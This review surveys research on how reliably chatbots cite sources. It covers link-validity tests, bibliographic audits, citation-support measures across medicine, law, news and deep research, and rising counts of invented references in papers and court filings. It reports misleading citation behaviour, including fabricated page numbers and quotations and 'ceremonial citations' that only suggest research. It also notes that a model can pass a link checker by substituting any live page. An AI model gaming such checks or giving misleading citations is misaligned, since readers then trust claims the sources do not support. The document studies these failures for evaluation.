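If the archive held 45% of vanished pages, the formula gives a negative number for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's agent, so the archive must have held more of theirs. Coverage of about 65% would explain nearly all their apparently invented links. Gemini's agent still has a high rate at either level of coverage. The correction doesn't change GPT-4o's rate, because it estimates the number of unarchived pages from the number of stale ones, and GPT-4o had none.

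### Letting a model test its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a free tool called urlhealth and gave it to three models, which could then check their links and replace bad ones before finishing an answer. According to its page on PyPI, the public library of Python software, the tool labels a link as live, dead, unknown or likely hallucinated. It also returns the address of any archived copy, so readers can still open a page that has disappeared.

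On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A breakdown in the same paper lists 2.4% for GPT-5.1 instead of 0.6%, perhaps because the breakdown includes links that the model proposed and then dropped. Between 10% and 20% of the links were "unknown", mostly because sites blocked the tool.

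How well the remedy works depends on the model. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, in one case for 14 rounds. The tool also checks only that a page exists, so a model can get a perfect score by replacing dead links with any live pages on the subject, even if they are poor citations.

### Bibliographic entries for 931 papers

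Someone compiling a reference list needs correct bibliographic details as well as a working link. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search switched on, the title and first author for each of 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The papers were either popular (among the most cited from 2010 to 2022), rarely cited (with a median of between 0 and 7 citations, depending on the field) or recent (published in 2025 or 2026).

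The table shows the share of bibliographic fields that each model got right, with the share of fully correct entries in brackets.

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91.7% (60.3%) | 93.4% (68.2%) | 93.1% (64.1%) |
| Rarely cited | 81.4% (42.7%) | 77.8% (49.0%) | 86.8% (49.6%) |
| Recent | 56.9% (23.0%) | 54.7% (28.8%) | 83.4% (39.3%) |
| All | 81.4% (46.1%) | 80.4% (53.0%) | 88.9% (53.6%) |

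The models got 83.6% of fields correct, but only 50.9% of entries had no errors. Most of the errors were less serious than inventing a paper. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, most often the issue number and the DOI. Another 3.5% were partly right, 1.0% came from a different source, and 1.8% were fabricated. Page numbers were fabricated most often, at 4.5%.

The scoring was lenient on authors and strict on titles. An author field counted as correct if the first author's surname was right. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, accuracy for that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, mostly because models shortened long author lists or formatted names differently. Many titles were marked wrong for small differences in wording or formatting. The 50.9% could therefore be too high or too low for a reader who mainly wants to find the paper.

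### When several fields fail together

Errors in this audit tended to occur together. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. When the first author was wrong, the title was also wrong in 71% of cases and the year in 74%. But only 33% of entries with a wrong title also had the wrong first author.

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this pattern to whole-entry substitution, in which a model finds the wrong paper and gives that paper's author, journal and DOI instead of those of the paper the user asked for. Small slips, such as a misformatted title, don't affect the other fields. The researchers recommend checking the author, journal and year, because at least one of them is usually wrong in a substituted entry. In their example about kidney surgery, only the journal revealed the error.

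But substitution can't explain much of the pattern. The researchers found that 895 of the 1,372 faulty entries had only one or two errors, and just 14 had at least three fields from another paper. Yet roughly 250 entries had a wrong or missing first author.

The count of 14 is probably too low. In the kidney-surgery entry, the judging software labelled the volume and page numbers as fabricated, although they fit the substituted paper. More substitutions may be among the 463 entries that the researchers classed as mixed. Omissions are likely to explain much of the rest, because a missing field counts as wrong. A reply with no usable entry fails every field at once, and there were 23 of these. A model that cites the preprint of a published paper can also get the journal, year and DOI wrong together, even though it found the right work.

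### How often chatbots search

Claude searched for 99.9% of the entries in this audit, Gemini for 97.6% and GPT-5 for 94.7%. GPT-5 wrote 49 entries without searching, 48 of them for popular papers (12.2% of the entries in that group). It got 85.1% of the fields right in those 49 entries, compared with about 93% for the popular papers it searched for. The papers it didn't search for may have been harder for other reasons, but the gap suggests that GPT-5 relied on its memory when it should have searched.

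More searching didn't guarantee better entries. GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per entry and Gemini only 8, yet Gemini was more accurate.

Chatbots search much less often when nobody asks for a reference. Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, half of which had originally led to a search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched in response to 83% of them, Grok 4.3 to 77%, DeepSeek V4 Flash to 58% and GPT-5.3 to 14%.

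Companies give their models written instructions about when to search. The researchers swapped these instructions between three OpenAI models, using copies that had leaked onto the web. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched the web in response to 634 messages, and with GPT-5.3's, 478. GPT-5.3 never searched in response to more than 169. Training therefore seems to affect how often a model searches more than the instructions do.

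GPT-5.3 usually answers everyday questions from memory. If the user then asks for a source, any search comes after the answer.

### Copying a record or remembering it

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they search. The models got 92.7% of bibliographic fields right for popular papers but 65.0% for recent ones, and the researchers argue that accuracy would not have dropped if search fully made up for missing knowledge.

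A chatbot that searches would do better on famous papers than on new ones even if it had no memory of any paper, because search works better for famous papers. A famous paper has complete entries on hundreds of pages, while a new one may have only a publisher's page that the search engine hasn't indexed yet.

The researchers' own results suggest that this effect is large. GPT-5, whose training data predate all the recent papers, got 59.7% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain that 25-point gap, which is almost as large as the 27.7-point gap between popular and recent papers. Gemini's accuracy was only 9.7 points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, although most of the recent papers weren't in its training data either. It uses Google's search, which may find new papers sooner.

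The rarely cited papers are somewhat better evidence for memory, because most of them had been online for years and the models still got only 82.0% of the fields right. But these papers also appear on fewer web pages. The audit didn't test the models with search off, which would have shown how much they can recall. Planting a false page number in the search results, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates, would show whether the models copy from those results.

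Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, came closer to testing this. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for their bibliographic entries under three setups. In the first, the model could search the web. In the second, it could search the computer-science index DBLP and typed out the entry itself. In the third, it only chose the DBLP record, and software copied the entry straight into a file. The results are averages over three runs.

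| Outcome | Web search | DBLP, typed by the model | DBLP, copied by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search, the model made the kind of errors one would expect if it were answering from memory. For instance, it changed the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad, and it made up page numbers when it couldn't find them. When given the DBLP results, it got no details wrong but often left some out.

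Rao and Callison-Burch cite these omissions as a sign that the model rebuilt the entries from memory. But a model working from memory would also get some values wrong, and Szeider found no wrong values. It seems more likely that the model copied some details from the search results and left out the rest, or that the results included DOIs but lacked other details, perhaps page numbers. Since omissions were also the most common error in the larger audit, many of those errors may have had nothing to do with memory.

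The share of wrong papers hardly changed between the three versions, because a vague description can fit several papers. Software copies a record's details correctly, but the model still has to pick the right record.

### Correcting entries from a database

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a similar remedy, a tool called clibib that fetches records from publishers' registries and other databases. In one version, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while they searched and wrote. GPT-5 got 69.2% of its entries fully right, up from 46.1%, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%. But the models also got 4.8% of the fields wrong that they had previously got right.

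In another version, the researchers made correction a separate step. They gave each model its finished entry and the database record, and the model only had to compare the two and correct its entry. The share of fully correct entries across all three models rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of previously correct fields got worse.

The researchers credit the separation, and a model probably does make fewer mistakes when it has one simple task. But the separate version also had an unfair advantage, because its software looked up each paper by the correct web address or DOI stored in the benchmark, while the models in the combined version had to find the DOI themselves. This advantage probably explains why the separate step repaired 57% of the fields that GPT-5 had taken from other papers, compared with 15% in the combined version.

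The results of about 70% are the more realistic guide for a user who has only a title. Someone who already has the DOI can fetch the record without a chatbot.

The tool and the answer key also drew on the same database service, which could have inflated the results. Rao and Callison-Burch found slightly larger gains in the three fields where they had also compared the answer key with other databases, so this probably wasn't a serious problem.

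### Records of works that never existed

These tests of bibliographic entries used only real papers, so they can't show what happens when somebody asks about a paper that doesn't exist. A search should reveal that it doesn't exist, but some web pages cite nonexistent works.

The librarian Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traces part of the problem to Google Scholar. When Google Scholar indexes a paper, it tries to match each item in the reference list to a document it already has. If it can't, it may create a record from the reference alone, labeled "[CITATION]" and with no link to a text. These records are useful for printed books and other real works that aren't online. But an invented reference can get a record too, and each paper that repeats it adds to its citation count.

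Tay describes a nonexistent paper, credited to two real researchers, that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He suspects that people created at least some of these references by mixing up similar works or copying reference lists without checking, though the journals were so poor that even the dates are doubtful.

When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it answered that the paper existed and linked to a page from another journal. That page only cited the same nonexistent paper. The paid version with reasoning sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post exposing the fake, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

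Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot is unlikely to read its records directly. But Tay points out that the records can spread through library catalogues and reference managers, and the papers that cite the fake reference are often on the open web. A chatbot that finds one of these papers may repeat the reference, and an author who trusts the chatbot may publish it again.

This is only one case, and nobody has measured how often chatbots pick up such references. Link checking wouldn't catch the error, because ChatGPT's link led to a real page. The user would have to notice that the page only mentions the paper.

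Looking up a reference in a stricter index is a better test. Tay says that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which many academic search tools use, appear to drop references they can't match instead of creating records for them. But if their matching is too loose, they may count an invented reference as a citation of a real paper it resembles, which hides the error.

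## Tests of whether the cited source supports the claim

A chatbot can cite a real page with a working link for a claim that the page doesn't support. In May 2025, a tester at the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was. ChatGPT correctly said that Francis became pope in March 2013 and was the first pope from Latin America, but it cited the Wikipedia article about Yle as the source. It also called Francis the current pope, more than a month after his death. The example comes from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which European broadcasters tested AI assistants' answers about the news.

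To find such an error, somebody, or another model, has to compare the claim with the text of the source.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Most tests of support use some version of two measures defined in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. It covers every statement about the outside world, however obvious, so a statement without a citation counts as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

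A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Suppose a chatbot writes four sentences about an invented bridge:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day. | A gives the date, B the traffic | Yes | 2 of 2 |
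| It closed for repairs in 2019. | C reports the closure, D is about another bridge | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The repairs cost £12 million. | E describes the repairs but gives no cost | No | 0 of 1 |
| It should last another fifty years. | None | No | none given |

Citation recall is 50% (2 of 4) and citation precision is 60% (3 of 5). If the chatbot dropped pages D and E, precision would rise to 100%, but half the answer would still be unsupported. If it cited all five pages after every sentence, recall couldn't fall, but precision would be very low.

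Under the rule for partial support, adding better evidence can lower precision. If the chatbot added a page F that gives both the opening date and the traffic, pages A and B would no longer count, and precision would fall from 60% to 33%.

Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. The bridge may well last another fifty years, and a chatbot that accurately repeats a false article can score 100% on both.

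### Medical answers

Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions with SourceCheckup, a system in which a language model splits each answer into statements and checks whether the cited pages support them. Doctors reviewed some of its results and mostly agreed with them. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

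The two figures for GPT-4o show that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If every answer had five statements and each had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of answers would be fully supported, but more than half were.

*Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* reports a much better result. Of GPT-4's 3,250 references, 2,867 were real, and 95.8% of the real ones "effectively supported the content". The other 383 were invented, and only 121 real ones didn't support the answer. The criterion seems easier to meet, because a reference can support the general content of an answer without supporting each statement in it. Like citation precision, the study also started from the references, so it wouldn't count unsourced statements.

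*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation. For example, a page about adult doses could fully support a chatbot's statement about a drug and still mislead a parent who is treating a child.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the company's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools in spring 2024. All three retrieve legal documents before answering, and the study compared them with GPT-4 working from memory.

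They registered 202 questions in advance, including bar exam questions, questions about recent changes in the law and questions with a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim ("misgrounded"). Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, gave the same overall verdict on 85.4% of 48 sampled answers.

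The last column leaves out incomplete answers and is calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

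Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate only because it gave no complete answer to most questions. When it did give one, it was about as unreliable as GPT-4. The comparison may still favor the legal tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably led it to guess more often.

These rates combine false statements with bad citations, so they aren't rates of unsupported citations alone. The two can overlap. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. In another answer, it said a court had recognised the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by the game's maker. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case as still valid and cited the later case that had overturned it.

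Each of these answers cites a real case, so LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test, and the rates are for products that are now more than two years old.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC also relied on human judges. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

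They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The average without Gemini is about 18%, so Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate.

The 31% also includes answers without any sources, so it doesn't measure unsupported citations alone. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and 54% of its answers contained attributions, such as "according to CBC News", that were wrong or impossible to verify. No other assistant made this error in more than 4% of its answers. The test may have encouraged the error, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The report suggests that Gemini responded to this request by naming the broadcaster without finding an article.

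Even so, the journalists found many citations to real pages that did not contain the claim. When asked about Chinese exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that were in neither of the sources it cited. Perplexity changed the words of a union leader whom the BBC had quoted accurately. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations. Yle's reviewers used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that are there only to suggest thorough research.

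Some of the journalists work for organizations that are in dispute with the companies they were judging. CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, is suing OpenAI over copyright. That is a reason for some caution about ratings such as "significant", but for much less caution about examples that anyone can check against the source.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in that test to 37% in 2025. The real improvement may have been larger, since the first test used paid versions of three of the four assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026, so the 2025 test seems not to have been repeated in full by then.

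Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from stories published by the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services between 9 and 22 February 2026. Six models answered the questions with search on, usually within a day of the story's publication.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
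|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

These scores can't be compared with the broadcasters' results, because the researchers checked whether the models chose the right option, not whether the cited pages supported it. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier. When the models had to answer one day's questions in their own words, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%.

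A wrong answer can still be supported by its citation, which matters when interpreting the errors. In a Hindi question about merchant sailors, the BBC article gave India's share of the world's seafaring workforce as 7%, while English-language maritime sources put it at 10% to 12%. A model that chose the higher figure and cited one of those sources got the question wrong, but its citation supported its answer. Another model could pick the right option and cite an irrelevant page without losing a point.

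### Deep research reports

Deep research agents write reports with far more citations for readers to check. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports using the same kind of search agent. Software then opened each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows results for six of the models.

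| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to working pages on the right subject, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of its claims. Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than the versions they replaced, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5.

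Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could make when searching. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read too much mixes up facts from different pages.

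The scoring may account for part of it. The judge compared each claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail twice, although Liu and colleagues' rule would count both citations. Reports based on more searches probably contain more such sentences. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover.

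The sample was probably small as well. The paper mentions 130 research questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so the main results may rest on 30 questions per model. The researchers, who work for the consultancy PwC, adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but don't report how often it agreed with people.

Scores on other benchmarks for the same kind of task vary widely. In one that Rao and colleagues describe, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% of the time for Claude with search. In another, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. It is therefore uncertain how often the sources cited in deep research reports support the claims, and none of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026.

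### Why a real source may not support the claim

A chatbot may give a wrong answer because it found the wrong page. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 wrong answers in their news test by cause. The models attributed 38.8% to a search that found nothing useful, 32.7% to a page on the right topic with different details, and only 3.3% to misreading the right page.

Chatbots sometimes can't access the right page. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and GPT-5 and Claude almost never cited it, relying instead on other outlets' reports of the same events. The user's question can also mislead the chatbot. When the researchers put a false detail into the questions, GPT-5 accepted it 64% of the time. Asking for a source for a mistaken claim creates a similar problem.

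These results are compatible with the finding by Onweller and colleagues that models usually cited relevant pages, since a maritime report with a different figure for Indian sailors would still count as relevant. The news test probably also understates other causes, because a model that only has to choose an option has little opportunity to add its own details.

Another possible cause is that the model read only part of the page. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which a search returns only titles, addresses and snippets, and the agent must fetch a page separately to read it. An agent that skips that step can cite an article after seeing only the snippet.

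A model can also blend several sources into a statement that none of them contains. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought ChatGPT had probably turned their summary into a quotation.

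Finally, the model may add something it remembers. Suzgun and colleagues' judges attributed 8.2% of the errors to models overriding what they had retrieved. In one question, the BBC gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, but the usual official figure is 4,096 km (about 2,545 miles). A model that gives the official figure and cites the BBC may be more accurate than its source, but the citation doesn't support the number.

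A finished answer rarely shows which of these happened. Suzgun and colleagues' judges had to infer the cause, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Experimenters can get better evidence by changing one thing and asking again:

| Possible cause | What to change or compare | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong page | Give the model a page that contains the answer | The error disappears |
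| Only a snippet read | Replace the snippet with the full text of the same page | The error disappears |
| Several sources blended | Compare the claim with every page retrieved, then supply one page at a time | Its parts come from different pages, and the error disappears when the model sees only one |
| Remembered detail added | Change the detail in all the retrieved pages | The original detail stays in the answer |

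Abbas and colleagues used the last of these methods when they planted false dates. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases for a different purpose, to test whether matching words are enough to get a source cited. Most audits of commercial chatbots can't use such methods, because outsiders don't control what the search returns.

Researchers who have access to an agent's intermediate steps can locate an error without changing anything. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence of a deep research report with the material available to the part of the system that wrote it: a plan, one-page research notes and a list of source addresses with their titles. A sentence that matches only a title suggests that this part never received the source's content. If the sentence matches a research note, someone still has to compare the note with the original page, because the note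 itself may contain the error.

### What a reader can check

A reader can quickly expose an invented reference by searching for its title, and will probably then distrust the rest of the answer too. With an unsupported citation, the same search finds a real publication, which makes the claim look more credible. Magesh and colleagues consider unsupported citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases for this reason. Unsupported citations also make up a larger share of the errors that remain when a chatbot searches the web, as the HalluHard results showed.

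Checking that a source supports a claim takes much longer than checking that the source exists. If an answer has 20 citations and looking up each title takes half a minute, a reader needs ten minutes to check that all the sources exist. If reading enough of each source to judge the claim takes ten minutes, checking support takes more than three hours. Few people check even that the sources exist. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

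A reader can often check a number, a date or a quotation by searching the page for it, but checking a court's conclusion or a study's overall finding requires more reading. For example, the disputed words in *Robers*, "any part", appear in the judgment, so a text search would seem to confirm Westlaw's answer, but the surrounding passage shows that the court decided the opposite.

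## Invented references found in published papers and court filings

When authors copy a chatbot's references into a paper or a court filing without checking them, the invented ones enter the public record, where researchers can count them. Unlike audits of chatbots, these counts cover only the invented references that people failed to catch, and those references come from whatever models and settings people happened to use.

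### 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three sites where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN).

Software looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic works, and the software repaired badly extracted titles and tried again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the software checked Google Scholar and accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers had cited it, so a nonexistent work that several papers had already cited would pass.

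Many of the remaining references were real works with garbled titles, or works that the databases don't cover. The rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that rate as ordinary error and attributed only the later increase to language models. If 1.0% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.4% afterwards, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented, though the method doesn't identify which ones.

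| Source | Papers checked | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate that papers from these four sources gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers appear to have extrapolated from a sample. The SSRN number looks too low because, at the site's rate of invented references, it corresponds to only about 40,000 references in total that month, roughly a tenth of the site's monthly average. The records for recent papers may have been incomplete.

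The researchers consider their total very likely a lower bound, because their matching accepts references with misspellings or with the wrong authors or year. But the total is a lower bound only if ordinary error stayed constant. Papers from 2025 cite many works from 2024 and 2025, which databases have had less time to index, so some of the excess may be real but very recent works.

Slow indexing is unlikely to explain most of the unmatched references. Papers whose wording suggests more AI use have more of them, and the same holds across arXiv subfields, where the correlation is 0.44.

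Invented references are most common in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers with one author or a small team. Before 2023, the last authors on affected papers had published 27% less than those on comparable papers in PubMed Central, and 73% less on SSRN. Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points.

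Existing checks miss most invented references. arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate number of papers with invented references, but the researchers estimate that 79% of such references still get through. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85% of the invented references were still there.

### Fabricated references in medical papers

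In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used AI to check the references in 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central received between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted each reference as fabricated if its title matched no existing publication, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Per 10,000 papers |
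|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 |

According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, though 18 of one paper's 30 references were fabricated. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

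Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too few details about the AI system. Her concern matters because fabricated references were rare. The team checked 97.1 million references, so a system that wrongly flagged one in 24,000 would produce as many false alarms as the total number of fabricated references the audit found. The researchers had validated the system on 500 records, but that test is reassuring only if most of those records were references the system had flagged. However, a constant rate of false alarms couldn't produce a tenfold rise.

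The two audits found very different rates in the same archive. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. At about 39 checked references per paper, 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% is about 20 times as high, and they estimate twice as many fabricated references for August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found in three years.

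Part of the gap may come from references that Topaz and colleagues left out. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives a total of 126 million references, so the team didn't verify about 29 million. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article argues that these lacked working identifiers, such as DOIs, and probably include the most blatant fakes. If 1.1% of them were invented, they would account for the whole gap. The larger estimate could also include real but unindexed works, which would explain some of the difference. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates. The growth is better established than the rate itself, because both teams found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

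### Court decisions

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, began collecting court cases involving AI-hallucinated material in April 2025. His public database listed 2,334 of them by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a decision qualifies if the court did more than briefly mention the use of AI and stated or suggested that one side had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes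 some cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

The number of entries in the database doesn't show how many references were invented. One entry may involve a dozen fake cases or none, because false quotations and misrepresented real cases also qualify. The database also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored or addressed in only one sentence.

US cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025, and had reached 668 for 2026 by late July, according to Langham (2026). But Charlotin's worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes mostly to better models and tools.

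Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. By 23 November, his database had 117 cases from the fourth quarter and 2,217 from earlier quarters. On 10 October, it had only 2,184 cases in total, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, so he must have added at least 33 older cases in the following six weeks. The third quarter may still gain more. Courts also issue decisions weeks or months after the filings they concern, so even a real decline would reflect what people filed earlier in the year.

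People who represent themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in October. Lawyers account for 587, including 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's separate UK list reached 100 entries in October, including suspected and disputed ones. He writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

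### Why the numbers rose while search spread

In Fan and colleagues' tests, search removed about four-fifths of wrong references. Yet invented references in papers kept rising as search became standard in chatbots, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues saw no sign of the rise levelling off.

The two trends are compatible, because the share of invented references in published work depends on three quantities:

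$$\text{invented share}=a\times f\times u$$

Here $a$ is the share of all references that come from chatbots, $f$ is the share of those that are invented, and $u$ is the share of the invented ones that authors miss. Search lowers $f$, but $a$ and $u$ can rise at the same time.

The table shows how many references chatbots would have to supply to produce the estimated shares for August 2025 if authors caught none of the invented ones. The two values of $f$ are illustrative, the first typical of a chatbot answering from memory and the second of one that searches well.

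| Source | Estimated invented share | Needed from chatbots if 40% are invented | Needed if 5% are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 4.8% | 38% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 0.7% | 5.4% |

If authors caught half of the invented references, every number in the last two columns would double. Either column is plausible, except perhaps for SSRN, where 38% seems high. A few authors may be copying references from chatbots that don't search, or many may be using chatbots that do.

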